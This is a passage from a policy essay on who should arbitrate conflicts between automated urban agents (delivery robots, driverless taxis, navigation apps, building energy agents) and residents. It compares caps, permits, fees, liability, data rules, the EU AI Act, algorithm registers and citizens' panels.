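The people inside the building may have no say in these decisions. In the example, the tenants' agent gives up a degree of comfort within 15 seconds, using authority it received earlier. The office workers in the warmer rooms do not take part, and nothing in the example guarantees them a share of the payment. Ghoroghi acknowledges that agents will often represent tenants who did not commission them, and that somebody has to choose the limits that protect those tenants. The proposed design includes ways to consent, object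 and leave, but the paper does not specify them. Leaving is a much weaker safeguard at home than at work, because a tenant who objects to the temperature rules may have to move.

### From one office to a city

Nobody has built the system, even for one building. Ghoroghi presents it as a research agenda with 12 open questions, and plans to work with a specialist in building physics on a model that is fast and accurate enough. The example covers one event, whereas a city district would produce thousands at once. Two buildings might each pass their own checks and still together overload a shared cable when they resume cooling at 16:00. According to Ghoroghi, the European Union's AI Act assesses systems and their providers one at a time and has no express procedure for interactions among many approved agents.

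Streets would be harder to govern this way than buildings. A verifier could block a change to a traffic signal because the city controls the signal, but it could not block a navigation app's shortcut in the same way because a driver makes the turn. It could easily hold a delivery robot to a maximum speed, but keeping the robot out of a wheelchair user's path would require predicting where that person was going. People can change direction in a second, so this is harder than predicting the temperature of a room, which warms slowly and according to known physics.

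Ghoroghi wants cities to have coordination rules that are *antifragile*, meaning that performance improves on average when disruptions vary more in size. Suppose a traffic system scores 80 on a day with a small disruption, 60 with a medium one and 50 with a large one. If half the days have small disruptions and half have large ones, it averages 65, compared with 60 if every disruption is medium. Ghoroghi stresses that this can hold only within a limited range, because a large enough shock overwhelms any system. The paper's running example is AntifragiCity, an EU-funded project on urban mobility in Bratislava, Larissa, Thessaloniki and Odesa.

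A rule could improve the average by sending all the diverted traffic through one neighborhood. Ghoroghi's last research question is how to identify such cases. The paper's approach is to entrench minimum protections for each group before looking for rules that improve the average.

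## Who arbitrates in each case, and the governance options compared

The table sets out the seven cases. A human driver made the choices in the first, and the conflicts in the sixth have so far happened only in simulations.

| Case | Agent's goal | Resident's need | Who bears the cost | Who decides | When | Resident's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 1920s | A fast trip | Safe use of the roadway | Pedestrians, especially children | City councils and police | Beforehand | Sue the driver |
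| Delivery robots, Pennsylvania | Finish the delivery | A clear sidewalk and curb ramp | Pedestrians, especially wheelchair users | State legislature; the robot's software on the spot | Beforehand and at runtime | Complain to the company; sue if injured |
| Delivery robots, Chicago | Finish the delivery | A clear sidewalk | People in the trial areas | City council; an alderman in one ward | During the trial, which ends in May 2027 | City complaint line, petition, vote |
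| Driverless taxis, California | Complete the ride | Fast emergency help, safe crossings | Patients, pedestrians, transit riders | Two state agencies | Beforehand, and after serious incidents | Complain to an agency; sue if injured |
| Navigation apps, Leonia | Shortest trip for each user | A quiet, safe street | People living on the shortcut | The app; later a state commissioner and courts | On every trip; four years in court | Ask the town to slow or close the street |
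| City-service software | One target per service | Time to cross, clean air, a clear path for ambulances | Anyone no service represents | A program, using the city's weights | Within about a second | None built in |
| Thermostats, Colorado | Keep demand below supply | A bearable temperature at home | Households locked out | The utility | By contract, then during the emergency | Call the company or leave the program |

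### Who pays, and when anyone decides

Most of the Colorado households had signed up for the program that locked their thermostats. In the other cases, the burden falls mostly on bystanders, who can't switch to another provider.

Delivery robots also tend to start operating before cities have rules for them. A pedestrian group warned a San Francisco supervisor's office about the robots in autumn 2016, but the office was too busy to act. About five months later, an aide learned from a blog that one was already in the city, according to Kovacic, Marvin and While's *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (2023). She called the public works department, the transportation agency, the police and the local supervisor, and none had known about it. In Santa Monica, Coco started operating without a business license, and the city ordered it to stop after residents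 complained of obstructed sidewalks, the Santa Monica Daily Press reports. Serve says it notified Long Beach before starting there, but the city was still working on its rules after the robots were in use, according to LAist's *Delivery bots*.

A company that arrives early can influence the rules. Kovacic and colleagues found that by 2019 California's local permits for sidewalk robots were largely based on Starship's machines. When Palo Alto revised its rules, the council agreed to Starship's requests for longer permits, more areas and a speed limit of 5 miles per hour instead of 2.4.

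A delay matters much more for an ambulance than for an empty taxi. The harm also ranges from a resident being stuck in her driveway for 20 minutes to a death, which compensation cannot repair. Severe harm therefore calls for limits that apply before or during a conflict, while minor harm can be left to a complaint procedure, which is cheaper and can take account of circumstances.

But a complaint procedure works only if residents can identify the agent. The D.C. Council requires delivery robots in Washington to display their operator's contact details. Residents can't tell by looking whether an app sent a driver down a side street, and some Colorado customers couldn't tell which program had changed their thermostat.

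### Six arbiters and four tests

An arbiter should know what happened, be accountable to the people affected, decide in time to help, and be accessible to bystanders. None of the six candidates meets all four criteria.

| Arbiter | What it knows | Whom it answers to | How fast it acts | Can a bystander reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Routes and camera footage, but little about people who went another way | Owners, customers and whoever issues its permit | Seconds to days | Usually, but it is judging its own case |
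| City | Its sidewalks and complaints, but often not the company's data | Local voters | Weeks to months | Yes, though visitors can't vote |
| State or national regulator | Crashes across many cities, but little about one street | Elected officials above it | Days after a serious injury, otherwise months | Mostly in writing |
| Court | What the two sides present | The law and higher courts | Months to years | Only with a legal claim and usually a lawyer |
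| Software | What its sensors measure | Whoever sets its goals | Less than a second | No |
| Residents, by vote or panel | Daily life on the street | Each other | Weeks to months | Yes, for those who live there |

Washington, D.C., relies heavily on companies to handle complaints about their delivery robots. The District Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices* asks anyone who sees a dangerous robot to report it to the company that runs it, with the time, the place and, if possible, the serial number. This is a sensible way to get a stuck robot moved, but a poor way to decide whether it should have been on that sidewalk. The city may also never learn of the complaint unless the resident writes to the department too.

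Arbitration can be divided among an elected body that sets limits in public, software or remote staff who apply them within seconds, and someone outside the company who hears complaints afterwards. Ghoroghi's proposed verifier for buildings has roughly this structure. On sidewalks, cities have paid least attention to the independent handling of complaints. When a wheelchair user reports a blocked ramp, usually nobody has to investigate and answer her.

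### Should a state be able to overrule its cities?

Pre-emption spares companies from negotiating with every council. Torsten Scholl, co-founder of the robot company TeleRetail, told Kovacic and colleagues that each American city and district seemed to have its own sidewalk laws, and that Sunnyvale had turned him away because its sidewalks were only for children and elderly people. Such negotiations are easier for large companies than for small ones. The Center for Data Innovation, which wants rules that encourage delivery robots, warns that burdensome local regulation can limit the adoption of a young technology.

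A council may also use a street rule to protect jobs. On October 1, 2026, Minneapolis's council voted 7–6 to require a paid human monitor with a driver's license and access to the controls in every driverless taxi. FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles* quotes a supporter who described the aim as protecting workers. An opponent objected that the sponsors had refused to wait for a research report and that disabled residents wanted the choice. The mayor could still veto the ordinance, which would otherwise take effect in October 2027. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but a monitor would defeat most of the purpose of a driverless taxi, and passengers from neighboring cities would have had no say in the rule.

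State law can also protect people in places that have no rules of their own. A statewide duty to keep curb ramps clear would have applied in Glendale and Long Beach from the robots' first day.

However, a company that persuades one legislature gets access to every sidewalk in the state, and any mistake in the law applies statewide. Pennsylvania's legislature dropped a ban on robots unreasonably interfering with pedestrians, and its cities cannot simply restore it. The officials who manage the streets have been among the robots' harshest critics. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* quotes the National Association of City Transportation Officials as saying the robots "should be severely restricted if not banned outright."

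Local control also lets cities try different rules. According to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*, Virginia law allows the robots to operate in the county, gives them the rights and responsibilities of pedestrians, and requires at least $100,000 of liability insurance. Washington, D.C., limits where each company may start operating and how many robots it may start with. Comparing the two could show whether the stricter terms help.

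San Francisco's experience weakens the case for leaving regulation entirely to cities. When it introduced strict permits in 2018, no company applied at first, and companies took their robots to more permissive places. A city acting alone can keep robots out but has little influence over how companies design them. This supports a state *floor*, a minimum protection that every city must provide, but not a *ceiling*, which stops cities from adding more.

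Ceilings make more sense for taxis than for delivery robots. Taxi rides often cross city boundaries, so one city's veto would also affect passengers from neighboring cities. Avride, by contrast, planned its Arlington service for a two-mile radius. Different rules in the next town matter little for a robot that seldom leaves its own, and nearly all the people it blocks are in the city that would write its rules. Even for taxis, a state that takes away the local veto should have to consider delays to fire engines and trolleys, which California's two agencies largely leave out when they approve an expansion.

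### Bans and caps

A ban is the surest way to keep robots from blocking a sidewalk, and the police or city staff can enforce it without any data from the company. But it takes the service away from customers who can't easily leave home, and it prevents the city from learning whether better-behaved robots would have been acceptable.

Strict permits can have nearly the same effect. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors allowed sidewalk robots for testing only, and the city's 2018 order required a human operator within 30 feet of each one. Postmates eventually obtained a permit but did not continue. San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) still limits an applicant to three robots. This is good evidence that strict conditions deter companies. Kovacic and colleagues did not measure whether the conditions made pedestrians safer.

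Caps let a city learn while limiting the harm, and they differ widely:

| Place | Limit at the start | Top speed on the sidewalk | Another condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 3 per applicant | 3 mph | Testing only |
| Boston | 12 | About 5 mph | No robots during parades or snow emergencies |
| Washington | 25 per company | 10 mph | A field test with disabled pedestrians |
| Pennsylvania | None that a city can set | 12 mph | Close supervision at first, unless waived |

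Limiting how many robots each company can run does not cap the total on a sidewalk. In July 2026 the District Department of Transportation (2026) gave permits to Serve and Coco, each for up to 25 robots in zones of up to one square mile during the first three months. If their zones overlap, pedestrians there could meet 50 robots, and a third company already had a permit.

A small trial can also make a large fleet look safer than it would be. Policy Options argues that in Canadian cities, incidents that are infrequent with a few robots could become a wider problem with many. Doubling the fleet roughly doubles how often a pedestrian meets a robot, but it can quadruple how often robots meet each other, because the number of possible pairs rises from 300 among 25 robots to 1,225 among 50. A city that raises its cap should therefore do so in small steps and watch for standoffs between robots.

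### Duties to yield

A duty to yield costs the public almost nothing and applies on every street at once, but a robot can obey it and still block the way.

A city or state could make the duty more precise by setting limits that inspectors can measure, such as the minimum clear width suggested for Chicago. Washington has moved in this direction by testing how robots interact with disabled pedestrians before it issues a permit. The department announced that every permitted company had passed, but didn't describe the test. If it published the method and results, wheelchair users could judge whether the test covered the situations they encounter.

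### Permits with conditions

A permit lets a city change the terms after it sees what goes wrong, and it gives the company something to lose. Santa Monica used this flexibility after its first encounter with Coco. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, the council placed a moratorium on autonomous robots but allowed remote-controlled ones in a pilot zone, then throughout the city. The City of Santa Monica's *Personal Delivery Devices* defines the permitted machines as ones whose movements a human operator actively controls, so someone can be responsible for each maneuver. Human control may help explain why the city receives few complaints, but nobody has compared Santa Monica with a similar city whose robots drive themselves.

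Permit conditions need to cover the harm that robots cause. Washington lets a company expand after three months if it has kept to its permit. Companies must report injuries and property damage to the department, and the city's law also requires them to report collisions, thefts and hacking. None of these categories clearly includes a robot that blocked a ramp. A company could therefore have a clean record even if wheelchair users had spent three months going around its robots.

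Cities can loosen conditions as well as tighten them. Washington's permit terms limit robots to 90 pounds without cargo. In September 2026 the council gave a final reading to a bill that, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *B26-0245* (2025), raises the limit to 275 pounds. If the speed limit stays at 10 miles per hour, a robot at the new weight limit could have about three times the kinetic energy and do more harm in a collision.

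San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, has written some of the strictest permit terms. National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!* explains that a business with reason to believe a robot has harmed someone must stop using it at once and report the incident within five business days. The county can suspend or revoke the permit. The rules cover robots in businesses that serve the public in unincorporated areas, so they apply mainly in shops and restaurants. They took effect on October 29, 2026, too recently to show results.

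### Machine-readable street rules

A robot's software cannot read a sign that asks it to take care near the school. Cities have therefore begun to publish some street rules as data, often in a shared format called the *Mobility Data Specification*, which Los Angeles originally developed for scooters. A rule for delivery robots could work like this:

1. The city draws an area on a digital map and attaches a limit, such as 3 miles per hour and no more than 12 robots between 3 and 4 p.m.
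2. It publishes the rule in a data feed.
3. Each company's software reads the feed and adjusts its robots' routes and speeds.
4. The company sends back the robots' locations, and the city checks them against the rule.

This is much faster than putting up signs, and the same rule reaches every company. It works best for limits on place, time, speed and number. Between tall buildings, satellite positioning can easily be off by more than the width of a sidewalk, so a location feed may show that a robot entered a closed area but not that it blocked a ramp. The city would need camera images or more precise location data to detect a blocked ramp.

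Publishing rules this way can also make them less visible to the public. The Baltimore City Department of Transportation (2023) requires scooter companies to place vehicles in "equity zones", which it defines by reference to its own data feed, so it can presumably move a boundary by editing the feed. That is useful during a fire, but a permanent change to who gets a service deserves a public notice in words and on a map that people can read.

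### Who gets to see the data

Companies already collect much of the data a city needs to judge them. D.C. Code's *Reporting requirements* (2023) requires operators to report the number of deliveries, each delivery's time, distance and route, and any collisions. With those figures, the city could calculate collisions per 100,000 deliveries. But the same section forbids the department to disclose the records to any third party, even in response to a freedom-of-information request, so residents have to trust the city's conclusions.

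Some secrecy is justified because a delivery route can show where a customer lives. *Opposition to Invasive Data Sharing Requirements for Dockless Mobility Devices* (2020), by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, raised privacy concerns about Washington's demands for data on shared scooters. Yearly totals for each neighborhood would reveal far less than individual routes. Washington could change its law to publish totals of deliveries, collisions and blocked ramps while keeping customers' routes private.

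Companies also offer cities data about sidewalk conditions. Tu reports that Robot.com, which operates in Washington, recorded about 35,000 data points in a year, including dips and heaves that could stop a wheelchair. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) praised West Hollywood for using such data to decide which sidewalks to improve. A few months into that program, Tu found that cities generally did not appear to be using the data for repairs.

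She found one exception. Coco identified three places on a busy street in Los Angeles where new curb ramps would make a whole area accessible, and the city built them. But Coco's robots needed the ramps too, and a company has less reason to point out an obstacle that stops a wheelchair but not its robots.

A city can also collect sidewalk data without allowing delivery robots. In the summer of 2026, Hoboken, New Jersey, tested robots that only surveyed sidewalks and curb ramps, and barred them from storing personal information, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. Better sidewalk data is therefore a weak reason to accept a delivery fleet that residents don't otherwise want.

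### Fees

A fee can pay for repairs, discourage companies from putting too many robots on the street, or compensate the public for the use of public space. The City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica City Council Clarifies Rules for Electric Devices* (2018) describes a fee meant to compensate the public. The council charged companies $1 a day for each shared scooter or similar device, much as it charged restaurants for outdoor tables.

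West Hollywood puts all the money it collects from delivery robot companies under its new program into a fund for accessibility improvements. The ordinance had its final reading in December 2025 (City of West Hollywood, 2025), and the program began in January 2026. Companies pay annual fees, a share of advertising revenue set at $4 per robot per day, and penalties if their robots break accessibility rules or leave the permitted area. The city's first contract, in 2020, had no such penalties. Tu cites an estimate that the program could raise $40,000 to $80,000 a year, which would pay for four to eight curb ramps if each cost $10,000.

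How a city charges delivery companies affects how they use their robots. Los Angeles has a flat permit fee, and the Los Angeles City Council (2025) considered a motion asking for alternatives, including a fee per trip. If a robot makes 10 deliveries a day, the average in Philadelphia, West Hollywood's $4 daily charge would add 40 cents to each delivery. The company could reduce this by using fewer robots and having each make more deliveries. With a fee per trip, it would pay nothing for the time a robot spent waiting on the sidewalk for an order.

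Neither fee depends on where the robot goes. The toll in the side-street example worked because it matched the harm each extra driver caused. An equivalent charge for robots would be high on a narrow sidewalk at lunchtime and close to zero on a wide, empty one.

PhillyVoice's *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (2026) describes a Philadelphia bill, introduced on October 29, that would tax robot deliveries at 5 percent or 50 cents, whichever is greater. Its sponsor wants to protect jobs and replace lost wage taxes, and the money would pay for free transit for low-income residents. At the city's current rate of about 120 deliveries a day, the 50-cent minimum would raise about $22,000 a year. A company might argue in court that the tax is a way around the state's ban on local regulation.

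Even when fees work, they can give a city a reason to overlook complaints. A city that funds curb ramps from robot advertising earns more when there are more robots. At $80,000 a year the incentive is small, but it would grow with the fleet.

### Liability and penalties

A person injured by a robot can sue, and the threat of a large award gives companies a reason to prevent serious collisions. The first difficulty is establishing who is responsible. In October 2025, an Uber Eats robot run by Avride collided with a cyclist in a bike lane in Jersey City. According to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center, the cyclist had a concussion and a broken collarbone, and the robot appeared to start leaving immediately before a bystander stopped it. A driver who leaves after hitting someone normally commits an offense. Requiring robots to stop, stay and alert a human after any contact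 would help victims, provided the robots could still be moved out of the way of an ambulance.

Lawsuits do little about minor obstruction, because a two-minute wait isn't worth hiring a lawyer over. Penalties can deter it, but only if somebody detects the violations. Suppose a city fines a company $500 whenever a robot blocks a ramp, but residents report only one blockage in 100, so the company pays an average of $5 per blockage. If the robots' records revealed every stop on a ramp, a $5 charge would give the company the same reason to avoid it, and each payment would be easier to accept. The city would have to check a sample of the records against what inspectors saw, since the company would save money by leaving out stops.

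### Arbitration while the agents are running

Only software or someone already at the scene can settle a conflict that lasts a few seconds. Tu describes a project in Helsinki in which Coco and the traffic-light company Swarco want robots to count people waiting at a crossing and request more time when there is a crowd. The robots' sensors could then help many pedestrians who are not customers. But this rule would give no extra time to a slow walker crossing alone, who may need it most.

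Helbing, Fanitabasi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of Smart Cities*, explain why a city can't hand such choices to a program by giving it the right goal. They consider it difficult, if not impossible, to write a single formula that reflects all of society's needs. A business often pursues one aim, but a city has to provide for prosperity, health, fairness and much else, and these can conflict.

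They prefer decentralized control. In their main example, each traffic light responds to short-term predictions of the vehicles about to reach it, which can produce shorter average travel times than a central plan. They also consider decentralized control more compatible with democracy. The efficiency claim has support from traffic research, but the claim about democracy doesn't follow from it. Each light still needs a rule about whose waiting counts, and if every light ignores pedestrians, the system is no fairer than a central controller that ignores them.

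Since the evidence for programs that arbitrate between city services still comes mainly from simulations, a reasonable first use would be settling conflicts where a mistake causes only a short delay.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed law on software that manages infrastructure, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that the AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to be a *safety component* in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt society.

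As adopted in 2024, the act requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. Those requirements were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date. Nobody can yet measure the effects of these requirements.

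Their reach may also be limited. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, describes the category as narrow because a system must meet several conditions. A program that prevents two conflicting green lights would probably qualify. One that only adjusts green times to shorten queues might not, even though it affects how long people wait to cross. A navigation app on a driver's phone is even less likely to qualify.

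The act offers residents little help even when a traffic system counts as high-risk. It gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, and requires many public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. But both provisions, as adopted, exclude critical infrastructure. The act is also aimed at system failures, while most of the conflicts here arise when systems work as intended.

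### Public registers of algorithms

An *algorithm register* is a public list of the automated systems a city uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. A typical entry gives the system's purpose, the data it uses, how people oversee it and whom to contact.

For a traffic signal, the most useful entry would state what the program minimizes and which limits it must stay within. If the entry listed "average vehicle delay", a pedestrian group could ask the council to add pedestrians' waiting time. An entry for a program like CityResolver should also list its weights and record who changed them and when.

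A register helps only if someone reads it and an arbiter has to respond, because the register itself decides nothing. City registers also tend to cover only the city's own systems. Companies own the app that sends cars down a side street and the software that steers a delivery robot, so to include them a city would have to make registration a condition of a permit or persuade the state to require it. San Mateo County's permit rules instead require businesses to keep a public log of complaints about their robots. Residents can learn more from such a log than from a register about what a robot has done to people, though less about how it works.

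### Citizens' panels

Residents can help write the rules before these machines arrive. Boston held workshops at three libraries where dozens of children and a few adults moved around a delivery robot and advised the city on how such robots should communicate and behave. The city also consulted its disability commission and a pedestrian group. According to the City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots*, their ideas went into the application that companies must complete. A robot company helped run the workshops, which made the demonstration possible but also gave it a chance to make a good impression.

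San Francisco brought residents' groups, companies and officials together in 2018 to discuss new technologies more broadly. They met monthly for six months and recommended a single office that companies and the public could go to, safety tests, and clear criteria for judging a trial. Kovacic and colleagues praise the attempt but point out that the process starts only when a company has a product to bring to market. By then, residents can influence where and how fast a robot travels, but have little say in what it is designed to do.

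A *citizens' panel* in the stricter sense chooses its members at random, which neither city did. Organizers usually invite people drawn by lot and balance the group by age, neighborhood and other traits. The members hear evidence from several sides before making recommendations. Random selection avoids the main fault of Chicago's ward survey, which only people with a strong interest were likely to answer. A random panel of 30 would still include few wheelchair users, so the organizers would have to invite a disproportionately large number of them.

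A panel is too slow and expensive for individual disputes. It suits questions that combine values and facts, such as how many seconds drivers should wait so that slower people can cross. The council should have to respond publicly to the panel's recommendations and explain any rejections. Boston's workshops led to written conditions, but in the summer of 2026 the city was still looking for companies willing to work under them.
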